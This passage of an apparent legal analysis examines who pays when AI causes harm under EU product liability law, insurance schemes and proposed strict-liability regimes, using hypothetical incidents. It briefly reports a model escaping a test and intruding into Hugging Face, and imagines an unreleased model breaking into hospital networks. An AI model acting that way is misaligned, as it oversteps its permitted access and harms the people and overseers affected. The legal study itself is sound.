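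Holding an importer or fulfilment service provider liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU works reasonably well for physical goods, which somebody has to ship and store. If a customer in Lyon subscribes to a model on an American developer's own website, the developer places the model on the market, and there may be no separate importer. There won't be a fulfilment service provider either, because the definition requires at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. A European subsidiary that sells the subscriptions might count as the importer, but it could have very few assets with which to pay compensation.

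The authorised representative is a more promising defendant. The AI Act requires most non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint one before releasing a model in the EU. The Directive defines an authorised representative as anyone established in the EU with a manufacturer's written mandate to carry out specified tasks, which seems to include the AI Act's representatives. A small firm that keeps a developer's documents and answers regulators' letters could therefore owe the €3.75 billion in PATHOGEN.

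A firm acting as a developer's representative would be wise to demand a guarantee from the developer. But the Directive sets no minimum capital for representatives, so a developer could appoint a company with €100,000 in the bank, leaving the families with an enforceable claim that the company couldn't pay.

### What a developer expects to pay

The limit on a company's assets also affects how much it has to gain from preventing a disaster. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster in a given year, *L* the total harm, *s* the share that victims can recover, and *A* the assets available to pay them. The company's expected yearly payment is then

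*p* × min(*s* × *L*, *A*).

The "min" means that the company pays either the recoverable harm or everything it has, whichever is less.

Suppose a developer has €50 billion in assets and runs a 0.1% yearly risk of causing €1,000 billion of harm, of which 40% is legally recoverable. Victims would be owed €400 billion but could collect only €50 billion. The developer's expected liability payment is therefore 0.1% of €50 billion, or €50 million a year, which is 5% of the expected harm of €1 billion a year.

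Widening the categories of damage would not change this. Even if victims could recover all €1,000 billion, the developer would still expect to pay €50 million, because its assets cover only 5% of the harm. Excluding business losses matters much more in OUTAGE, where the recoverable €400 million is well below what a large developer owns.

The same limit weakens the developer's incentive to invest in safety. A safeguard that halves the probability of the disaster prevents €500 million of expected harm a year but saves the developer only €25 million in expected damages. If the safeguard costs €100 million a year, the developer would lose money by adopting it, even though society would gain. The developer has even less reason to make a disaster smaller. Cutting the harm from €1,000 billion to €200 billion prevents €800 million of expected harm a year but saves the developer nothing, because the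 €80 billion in recoverable damages would still bankrupt it.

The formula leaves out other reasons for care. Shareholders don't want to lose the whole company, and its executives might go to prison. Another liable business, such as a company that built the model into its product, may also have money. But the value of *A* may be too high. Much of an AI developer's value lies in expected future profits, which could disappear the day after a catastrophe. A developer could also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

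### A manufacturer that went bankrupt

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French authorities stopped sales in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation within weeks. By then, around 300,000 women in dozens of countries had its implants. A criminal court later convicted its founder of fraud, but the company had almost no money left to compensate the women.

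French law required PIP to have liability insurance, but the policy covered only harm that occurred in France. A German patient known as RB challenged that restriction. In 2020, the Court of Justice ruled that the EU's general ban on discrimination by nationality did not apply, because EU law did not regulate insurance for makers of medical devices. Neither the 1985 Directive nor its replacement requires manufacturers to have insurance.

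With the manufacturer gone, many women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified PIP's quality system. They had to show that the certifier was at fault, which no-fault liability is supposed to make unnecessary. In 2017, a French court ordered TÜV to provisionally pay 20,000 women €3,000 each, or €60 million in total, and years of litigation followed.

Article 10(16) of the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires manufacturers to have "sufficient financial coverage" for their product liability, in proportion to the type of device, its risk and the size of the company. This rule covers AI systems that are themselves medical devices. Neither the AI Act nor the 2024 Directive has an equivalent for general-purpose models, which could injure far more people than a breast implant.

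AI companies can fail as well. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, noted in October that the chatbot company Character.ai had filed for bankruptcy. Megan Garcia had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots were responsible for her son's suicide. Loughran and Jones, in *Artificial intelligence on trial*, report that an American court allowed her claims to proceed. Lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but anyone with an unpaid claim against the company now has to compete with its other creditors.

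### Compensation schemes

Article 8(5) is the Directive's only provision for victims of a bankrupt manufacturer. It allows Member States to use existing compensation schemes for particular industries or set up new ones, preferably without public money, but does not require them to do either.

A scheme can also help where nobody is liable under the Directive, so it could pay the 30 families in INTERNAL MODEL even if the developer proves that it never released the model. But Article 8(5) refers to damage from defective products, so a bakery that lost four days' sales in OUTAGE would need a scheme under some other law.

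At a German parliamentary hearing in April 2026, the federation of German consumer organisations said lawmakers should respond if future incidents show a need for compensation schemes (Deutscher Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026). It wanted a fund like Germany's travel guarantee fund, with no state money.

Germany created the travel fund in 2021, after the tour operator Thomas Cook collapsed. Thomas Cook's insurer's liability was capped at €110 million, much less than its German customers had lost, and the government made up the difference. Tour operators now pay into the fund in advance. The consumer federation's plan for product liability would create a fund only after incidents had occurred, so the first victims might be harmed too early to benefit.

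A fund would pay victims faster than a bankruptcy court would, but it wouldn't necessarily make developers more careful. If every developer pays the same percentage of its revenue, a developer that spends heavily on safety subsidises one that doesn't. Charging riskier companies more would solve this, but only if someone could measure the risk.

### How insurers have treated AI risk

Insurers normally do that kind of measuring, but in 2025 and 2026 many of them were trying to limit their exposure to AI. *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard company policies. Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions yet.

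In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for most American commercial insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. One version excludes both bodily injury and advertising claims, while another leaves bodily injury covered. Victims with claims like those under the 2024 Directive would be much better off if the company that injured them had the second version. European policies may be worded differently from these American forms, but *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), published by the German trade publication AssCompact, also warned that the new German act could leave gaps in businesses' existing policies.

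Most policies don't mention AI. The broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this "silent" category, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times. Silence may help the policyholder. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* describes insurers arguing that standard policies weren't written for autonomous AI, but adds that the ordinary rules for interpreting policies favour the policyholder. Victims might still have to wait while the company and its insurer dispute coverage.

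Brokers have resisted the exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

Specialist AI insurance policies have low limits. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, roughly an eighth of the €400 million maximum that victims in OUTAGE could claim. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it.

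Insurers worry more about thousands of claims at once than about one large claim. aicentral reports that Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. But a fault in a widely used model could affect all of an insurer's customers on the same day.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a €10 million claim. It expects ten claims, or €100 million, a year. If the claims are independent, it will face more than 20 in a year less than once every 500 years, so it can manage with reserves of a few hundred million euros. If all 1,000 companies rely on one model that fails once a century, the average loss is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and then owes €10 billion at once. An insurer with the same reserves would go bankrupt after paying less than a tenth of the claims.

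Developers seem to expect something of this kind. Kahn relays an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing for a large incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, power or water.

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear accidents are also rare but can cause losses that no company could pay, and governments created a separate liability system for them. Article 2(3) of the 2024 Directive excludes damage from nuclear accidents where an international convention ratified by Member States covers it.

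Under the Paris Convention, which applies in France, Germany and several other EU states, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it was not at fault. It is the only company liable, so victims don't have to work out whether the reactor's designer or a valve supplier caused the accident. The operator must have insurance or other financial security. In states that have also joined the Brussels Supplementary Convention, public money provides two more layers of compensation. The amounts below have applied since 2022.

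| Source of money | Minimum total available after this layer |
|---|---|
| The operator, through insurance or other security | €700m |
| The state where the plant is located | €1.2bn |
| All the states in the Brussels convention together | €1.5bn |

If the same arrangement applied to AI, the victims in PATHOGEN would have €1.5 billion available for their €3.75 billion of losses, even if the developer were a bankrupt start-up. That is three times what a start-up with €500 million could pay.

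However, these sums are tiny compared with the cost of a major nuclear accident, which France's nuclear safety institute estimated in 2013 at about €430 billion. States may require more of operators than the convention does. German law, for example, sets no limit on operators' liability, but requires up to €2.5 billion of cover for a large power plant.

Japan also had unlimited liability for nuclear operators when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, but it required cover of only ¥120 billion for a power plant. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and the operator could pay it only because the government lent it money. The 2024 Directive likewise sets no ceiling on AI developers' liability, but it does not require them to have any cover.

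In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act does cap liability for nuclear accidents. Each operator buys $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute afterwards, up to about $16 billion in total. This works because the cost is shared across more than 90 reactors, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so each would have to promise far more. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but leaves a gap between the money available and the possible damage.

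### Compulsory insurance and its price

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout, who studies insurance for AI, proposed adapting the nuclear liability system to AI. Developers of frontier models would have strict, exclusive and limited liability for catastrophic accidents and for events that could easily have become catastrophic, and they would have to insure against that liability. He expects insurers to inspect developers, model the risks and press for stricter regulation, because they would have to pay for the failures.

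The obvious objection is that nobody knows what to charge. If a €100 billion loss had a 0.1% yearly probability, the premium to cover it would be €100 million a year, before costs and profit. If experts can't tell whether the probability is 0.01% or 1%, the right premium could be anywhere from €10 million to €1 billion. Loughran and Jones, who work on insurance analytics at Moody's, describe insurers as used to technologies that spread slowly and whose dangers emerge gradually. AI may spread quickly, and its dangers may emerge suddenly.

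Trout answers that nuclear insurers also started without a record of disasters and had to reason from the design of the plants. That is a fair point, but an engineer can calculate how much pressure a reactor vessel will withstand, and nobody can do a comparable calculation for how a new model will behave. A premium based on a guess can still be better than none, since charging a careless developer twice as much as a careful one gives both a reason to improve. But a private insurer that guesses too low would go bankrupt along with the developer.

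In a second paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout suggests that the state should insure the largest risks and charge developers a fee based on them. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risks in a survey, with payments designed to reward honest answers. The fees would help pay for safety research. The Journal reports that some people in the industry have also called for government backing in the United States. If the government charged too little for that backing, taxpayers would be paying for developers' risks.

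Critics make the same complaint about ceilings, but a ceiling's effect depends on its level. In the €1,000 billion example, the developer expects to pay €50 million a year without a ceiling. A €10 billion ceiling would subsidise the developer by cutting that to €10 million. A €100 billion ceiling with compulsory insurance for the full amount would raise its yearly cost to at least €100 million, because it would have to buy cover for losses beyond its own assets. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering a ceiling as a reward to developers that meet strict safety standards. That makes sense only if, without the ceiling, the developer could owe more and would be able to pay it.

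In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The proposal would have capped compensation for deaths and injuries from a single operation of a system at €2 million. If PATHOGEN counted as one operation, each family would have received €200.

Article 15 of the 2024 Directive now prevents a Member State from introducing any cap on claims under it. A state could probably still require AI developers to carry insurance, as France did with makers of medical devices, because compulsory insurance doesn't limit or extend anyone's liability and Recital 11 leaves insurance schemes outside the Directive's scope. However, a developer might challenge the requirement as a barrier to trade within the EU, and insurers would have to be willing to sell the cover.

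### Charging for disasters that nearly happened

Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, noted that OpenAI had identified itself as the source of the July intrusion and was solvent, so the main obstacle to a claim under American law would be proving fault. After a real catastrophe, the company might not be solvent. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil therefore proposed collecting the money earlier. If an AI system caused a small accident that could have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the larger risk the developer took. He would allow this even if nobody at the company had been reckless or malicious.

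In the €1,000 billion example, the developer's expected payments fall €950 million a year short of the expected harm. If the same risky behaviour also causes a smaller accident every ten years on average, punitive damages of €9.5 billion for each accident would make up the shortfall. A developer with €50 billion could pay that. If the smaller accidents happen only once a century, the damages for each would have to be €95 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. The method therefore works in this example only if the smaller accidents happen more often than about once every 50 years.

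The court would also have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that never happened, which is as hard for a judge as for an insurer. A developer facing a €9.5 billion penalty for a near miss would have a strong reason to keep it secret. Compulsory insurance has some of the same problems, but the insurer can investigate before anything goes wrong and change the premium each year as it learns more.

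The 2024 Directive provides no basis for punitive damages, since it requires compensation only for damage and the losses that result from it. A Member State that allowed punitive damages in claims over defective products would probably breach the Directive's ban on stricter national rules. German courts have refused to enforce American punitive damages awards because they conflict with basic principles of German law, so a victim who won one in California couldn't collect it from a developer's assets in Munich.

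## What other law can cover, and what would need new law

People and companies that can't claim under the 2024 Directive may still have claims under other law. Article 2(4) preserves rights based on a contract or on grounds other than a product's defectiveness, such as carelessness. Article 6(3) also preserves rights to compensation for kinds of damage outside the Directive's list. The EU has no common rules for fault claims over AI, as Baker McKenzie notes, so a victim's chances depend on national law.

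### Contracts and personal data

The payment company in OUTAGE bought the agent, so it can sue the seller for breach of contract, even though it is not a natural person. It can also claim lost business, unless the contract limits damages. Article 15 overrides such limits only for claims under the Directive. If the agent costs €2 million a year and the contract caps damages at one year's fees, a company that lost €400 million recovers half a percent of its loss. Many national laws make a cap unenforceable if the supplier caused the loss deliberately or through gross negligence.

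The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which explains how English law applies to new technology, thinks contracts will be the most important source of liability in many commercial disputes over AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement*. That is probably true elsewhere in Europe, but contracts don't help the shops in OUTAGE much, because the payment company's standard terms may limit what it owes them for an interruption.

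Data protection law could help some of the voters in MANIPULATION. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people claim compensation for non-material damage, and the Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that claimants must prove this damage but that it need not be serious. Suppose the company unlawfully used records of people's political opinions to tailor the assistant's answers. If two million voters each proved damage worth €100, the company would owe €200 million. But voters would have no claim under the GDPR if the assistant gave everyone the same false answer without using their data, because the claim depends on the misuse of data.

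Article 2(4)(c) also preserves special liability systems, such as Germany's rules on medicines, but only those that existed on 30 July 1985. A state can't use this exception for a new system covering AI.

### A hospital sues for negligence

In INTERNAL MODEL, suppose a hospital in Lyon spends €5 million rebuilding its network and loses €7 million from cancelled operations. The hospital can't claim under the Directive because it is a company, and the families of the dead patients can't if the developer proves that it never released the model. The hospital and the families can still sue for negligence.

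The EU's Rome II Regulation (2007) determines which country's law applies to most claims outside contract. Under Article 4, the general rule is that the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, wherever the harmful conduct took place. French law therefore applies to damage at the hospital in Lyon, and German law to damage at one in Munich, even if the developer ran its test in Oregon. A court can depart from this rule if the case has a manifestly closer connection with another country.

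Article 5 has a separate rule for damage caused by products, which depends largely on where someone marketed the product. Nobody has marketed the model in INTERNAL MODEL, so a court would probably apply Article 4 instead. Under Article 17, the court must also, as far as is appropriate, take account of the safety rules in force where the developer acted. Compliance with Oregon's rules might therefore be evidence of care, but it wouldn't decide the case.

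Rome II doesn't determine which court hears the case, and it doesn't bind American courts. If the hospital sues in California because the developer's money is there, the California court will use its own rules to choose which law applies.

Under Article 1240 of the French Civil Code, the hospital must prove fault, damage and a causal link. French law doesn't limit compensation to a fixed list of losses, so the hospital can recover the €7 million it lost from cancelled operations if that loss is a certain and direct result of the fault. Proving fault is harder. Weil, writing about American law, explains that a claimant would have to establish what counts as reasonable care in training, testing and containing a frontier model, although even developers can't verify whether a model will behave as intended. The developer also has most of the evidence.

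An employer is generally liable for what an employee does wrong at work, even if it hired and supervised the person carefully. The rule doesn't cover AI agents, because they aren't legal persons, so the hospital has to find a failure by the company or its staff. Weil doubts that OpenAI was unreasonable to relax its models' safeguards for the July test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, given what the company knew then. A claimant might do better to criticise the monitoring. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. Developers now know that a model can escape from a test, so a court could reasonably expect better containment in 2028 than in June 2026.

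### The same escape in Munich and Milan

German law covers less financial loss. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code protects life, health, property and a few other rights, but not wealth in general. In 1958, the Federal Court of Justice refused to compensate a factory for production it lost when builders cut a power cable. In 1964, the court allowed a poultry farmer to recover for eggs that spoiled in an incubator during a power cut, because the eggs were his property. In OUTAGE, a German supermarket could therefore claim from a careless developer for thawed food, but probably not for sales it lost while its tills were down.

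Claimants can also recover financial losses under section 823(2) if the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like them. In *QB v Mercedes-Benz* (2023), the Court of Justice held that EU rules on approving vehicles protect individual buyers as well as the public. German courts then began awarding buyers of cars with illegal emissions devices 5% to 15% of the price, even if the manufacturer was only negligent. A supermarket could argue that the AI Act's duties on systemic risk protect businesses in the same way. The developer would answer that every car comes with a certificate addressed to its buyer, whereas the supermarket has no connection with the model. The developer's argument seems stronger, but no court has decided the point.

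A hospital in Milan would have the best chance of the three. Under Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code, anyone who causes damage through a dangerous activity is liable unless they prove that they took all suitable precautions. The hospital would still have to persuade the court that testing such a model is a dangerous activity.

Italy has also made AI claims easier to prove. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes Legislative Decree 160/2026, which has been in force since 30 September. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the other side or a third party to hand over evidence such as system logs and risk documents. If the defendant refuses without good reason to produce documents that the AI Act requires, the court can treat the claimant's account as admitted. A third party that refuses to hand over evidence risks a penalty of only €1,500 to €10,000.

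When the AI Act has been breached, the decree also presumes that the breach caused the damage. Certified compliance doesn't by itself protect a company from liability. But the decree doesn't create strict liability, and its presumption may not help claimants in INTERNAL MODEL because the AI Act exempts testing before release. It should help them more in PATHOGEN if the developer skipped a compulsory test.

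### What full harmonisation forbids

Article 3 of the Directive limits a state's power to let these claimants recover damages without proving carelessness. The rule dates back to *González Sánchez* (C-183/00), decided in 2002.

María Victoria González Sánchez said that a blood transfusion at a Spanish clinic infected her with hepatitis C. She relied on Spain's 1984 consumer law, which was more favourable to her than the 1994 law implementing the 1985 Directive. The Court of Justice held that Spain couldn't keep a general liability system that had the same basis as the 1985 Directive but was more generous to claimants. That directive had no clause allowing stricter national rules, and lawmakers had adopted it partly to stop differences between national laws from distorting competition. People could still bring claims based on fault.

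The court applied the same reasoning in *Skov* (2006), where customers caught salmonella from a shop's eggs. Danish law made the shop liable whenever the producer was liable without fault. The court rejected this because the 1985 Directive already specified when a supplier was liable, but the court allowed Denmark to hold the shop liable when the producer was at fault.

In *Dutrueux* (2011), a defective heated mattress burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery at a French public hospital. French law made the hospital strictly liable for the equipment it used. The EU Court of Justice allowed this because the hospital had used the mattress to provide a service and was not part of the chain that made and sold it. The only condition was that the mattress's producer could still be sued under the 1985 Directive.

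### Strict liability for running a model

*Dutrueux* supports a national law that makes businesses liable for AI they use but didn't build. Under such a law, a hospital that installs another company's diagnostic AI agent would have to compensate any patient it harms, and could then try to recover the money from the developer.

The ruling doesn't directly cover a developer that runs its own model, as in INTERNAL MODEL, because the developer is also the manufacturer. Recital 9 of the 2024 Directive is more useful here because it lists "strict liability of operators" for damage caused by genetically engineered organisms as an example of national law that the Directive leaves alone. Germany's Genetic Engineering Act contains such a rule. If an altered organism escapes from a laboratory and makes people ill, the operator is liable without fault, even if it created the organism and never intended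 to sell it.

If the organism is replaced with a model, the case is close to INTERNAL MODEL. If a company can be both the maker and the strictly liable operator of a dangerous organism, it is hard to see why Article 3 would forbid the same rule for a dangerous model.

The wording of the rule would matter a great deal. A law making companies liable for AI that is "less safe than people may expect" would repeat the Directive's defect test, and *González Sánchez* would probably block it, at least for claims by natural persons. Lawmakers could instead make whoever runs a model above a certain level of capability liable when the model breaks into other people's computers. That law would rest on a different ground, because the operator would owe compensation even if the model was as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. A developer could still argue that this was really a product liability law,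 since a model that breaks into hospitals is nearly always defective. The recital answers that argument well for models in internal use, but less persuasively for a model already on sale, where the Directive gives victims a claim against the manufacturer.

A claim under an operator law also wouldn't depend on whether the developer had released the model. The legislature could cover companies' losses. It could also cap liability, since Article 15 bars caps only on claims under the Directive. The German genetic engineering law caps liability at €85 million.

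France may already have a rule like this. Article 1242 of its Civil Code makes a person liable without fault for damage caused by things in their keeping, and courts treat the keeper as whoever had the use, direction and control of the thing. A developer running a test fits that description, but it is disputed whether software without a physical form counts as a "thing". The developer would also argue that a claim against it as the maker of an unsafe product belongs under the Directive.

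An operator law would have to define who counts as a model's operator. In PATHOGEN, it could be the developer that hosts the model or the criminal who gives it instructions. If the criminal had downloaded the model and run it on his own computers, he would be the only obvious operator, and suing him would be pointless.

### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sue for fault. Wiggin's *EU AI Liability Directive* quotes the Commission's explanation that victims must prove a wrongful act or omission, which AI's complexity, autonomy and opacity can make difficult. The proposal left the meaning of fault to national law but would have made claims easier to prove in two ways.

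Under the first, disclosure, a court could order a company to produce evidence about a high-risk AI system if the claim was plausible and the claimant had already tried to get the evidence. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume that the company had breached its duty of care.

The second was a presumption about causation. Fault claims over AI often allege that a company's carelessness led to a harmful output, which then caused damage. The proposal would have let a court presume that the carelessness led to the output if this was reasonably likely and the company had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

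This would not have solved the main difficulty in PATHOGEN. If the developer had skipped its tests for biological risks, the court could have presumed that skipping them was why the model gave dangerous answers. But the families would still have had to prove that the criminal would have failed without those answers.

The 2022 proposal would have helped companies as well as people claim for any loss that national law recognises. In INTERNAL MODEL, the hospital probably couldn't have used the disclosure rule, because an unreleased general-purpose model isn't a high-risk system. For systems that aren't high-risk, the presumption of a causal link would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. Claimants would still have had to prove fault unless the disclosure rule helped them, and a bankrupt developer would still have been unable to pay.

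In September 2024, the European Parliament's research service recommended a broader law that would cover general-purpose AI, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. Mondaq's *Tackling AI Liability* adds that the service also wanted the law to cover discrimination and pure economic loss. The service criticised the Commission for not properly analysing strict liability combined with caps, and favoured strict liability for AI systems that the AI Act bans.

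The Commission said in February 2025 that it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal was already in trouble. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that supporters in Parliament mainly blamed technology companies, which had pushed for simpler rules.

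The proposal also met opposition inside Parliament, where the internal market committee rejected it by 32 votes to 15 in May 2025 and called it premature, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member in charge of the file, argued that one set of rules would be simpler for companies than 27 national liability laws. He was also willing to drop the idea if it added no value, as Stieffatre reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. In December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

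### The positions in 2026

After the summer's incidents revived the argument, Voss and three other MEPs, Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, asked the Commission in September 2026 for an AI Liability Act. Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI* reports that supporters think the current rules don't fully deal with compensation and don't cover models during training and testing. In written question E-10-2026-003743, lawmakers also called for the withdrawn directive to be brought back.

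Parliament debated the subject on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back. Van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The 2024 Directive already treats AI much like the charger, provided the AI has reached the market and has injured a person or damaged their belongings. Stanciuc reports that van Sparrentak also wants the new act to cover testing and development. The Directive is weakest at those stages, when the AI is not yet a product on sale.

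Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. She said that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones, and that Europe has to lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules. Voss, who is also on the centre-right, disagrees. His adviser Kai Zenner argues in *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* that clear liability would encourage companies to adopt AI by turning uncertain risks into ones insurers can price.

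Commissioner Jozef Síkela said in the debate that the Commission had supported the withdrawn directive but had met "a big reluctance" from national governments and saw no prospect of agreement soon. He added that the AI Act and the 2024 Directive already cover some aspects of liability, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). His colleague Henna Virkkunen has gone further, repeatedly calling the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

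The two sides are partly talking about different things. A law that requires developers to test their models may prevent an escape, but it doesn't compensate a hospital harmed by one. Kokalari could accept this and still think existing compensation law is enough. Her side's best argument is that the 2024 Directive is only just starting to apply, and nobody knows yet how courts will use its presumptions. That is a reason to wait before changing the presumptions, but a weaker reason to leave internal models uncovered, because that limit is in the Directive's wording and more experience won't remove it.

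The Commission has been focusing on enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported on 24 November that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their incidents, including how many there were and where the EU was affected. The newsletter also covers an open letter from three civil society groups and others urging the EU to use its full powers, up to fines and removing models from the market.

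### What a fine can do

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The AI Act caps these fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the company in OUTAGE developed its own model and has a turnover of €5 billion, it could be fined up to €150 million for breaching its duties. None of that would go to the businesses that lost €9 billion. Benifei criticises the AI Act for allowing fines that punish a company without compensating anyone.

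If the company is close to bankruptcy, the fine could leave less money for the victims. Regulators should at least consider this before deciding when to fine and how much.

Unlike a compensation claim, a fine doesn't require an injured person. The AI Act bans certain manipulative and deceptive techniques, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. In MANIPULATION, the Commission or a national authority might therefore be able to fine the company even though no voter can sue it. The ban covers only techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so it may not apply if the assistant was merely unreliable.

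### Treating frontier AI as a dangerous activity

Weil and Porcaro both want American courts or legislatures to treat advanced AI like blasting with explosives, for which American law imposes strict liability because it stays dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues that frontier AI meets this test because OpenAI's precautions in July failed even though they were not obviously careless. He would make developers liable. Porcaro suggests making both the company that hosts a model and the user liable for the full harm.

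For INTERNAL MODEL, this would remove the two main obstacles, because the families wouldn't have to prove a defect or show that anyone had released the model. The development-risk defence would also disappear, because liability would be based on the dangerous activity of developing or running the model, whether or not anybody could have found the flaw.

The approach works less well in the other cases. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical harm, which would exclude most of the losses in OUTAGE. In PATHOGEN, a court might decide that a criminal's deliberate attack is not the kind of accident the doctrine covers. American courts also hesitate to apply it to common activities. Using a frontier model is common but training one isn't, so Weil's version is easier to defend than one that would make an office worker liable for a chatbot.

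Some American proposals are narrower. Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make developers liable for an AI's conduct if it would be wrongful for a human, but only if no user or intermediary intended that conduct or was negligent. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

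German judges leave new forms of strict liability to the legislature, so they are unlikely to adopt Weil's idea without a statute. The EU could pass one for all its members, and Article 3 wouldn't prevent this because it binds only the Member States. Bertolini's proposed strict liability for high-risk systems uses the AI Act's definition of "high-risk", as Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* explains. The proposal might cover the agent in OUTAGE, which helps to run critical infrastructure, but it would probably miss the models in PATHOGEN and INTERNAL MODEL.

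| Measure | Limits of the Directive that it would address | What victims would still face |
|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive, as proposed in 2022 | None directly, but fault claims, which companies can also bring, would be easier to prove | Usually proving fault, and proving that the output caused the damage |
| The research service's broader version | The closed list of damage, by adding pure economic loss and discrimination | Depends on whether lawmakers chose fault or strict liability |
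| A liability act covering testing and development | The exemption for unreleased products | Depends on the kinds of damage it covers |
| Strict liability for high-risk systems | Proof of a defect | No help with most general-purpose models |
| Strict liability for dangerous AI activities | Proof of a defect, the development-risk defence and the exemption for unreleased products | Proving causation, and recovering purely financial loss |
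| AI Act fines | None | No compensation |

None of these measures makes sure that a developer can pay, although Weil would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance.

### Small firms and open models

Kahn writes that strict liability might not work, could discourage open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer liable for what its customers do with a model might prefer to offer legal advice or medical software itself, where it controls how people use the model, instead of selling access to many smaller firms.

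Small firms would also find the same risk harder to bear. Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance each year of causing €10 billion of harm. The expected cost is €1 million a year, which is 0.02% of revenue for a company with €5 billion in revenue but a third of the budget for a laboratory with €3 million. This doesn't necessarily justify excusing the laboratory, since its victims would be hurt just as badly. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying strict liability only to the most capable models, which few small firms can afford to train.

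A new law could copy a protection that the 2024 Directive already offers small software companies. Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree with that company not to pass the cost of a claim back to it. The injured person can still sue either company.

Open models are the hardest case. A developer that hosts a model can watch for misuse and close an account, but one that has published the weights can do neither. Developers see this as a reason not to make them pay for what strangers do. But because publication can't be undone, there is also a reason to make them think harder before publishing. If lawmakers exempted free, non-commercial models, as the Directive does for open-source software, universities could keep publishing their work. But if the criminal in PATHOGEN used one of those models, the families could again sue only him,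 unless they could prove that the publisher had been careless.
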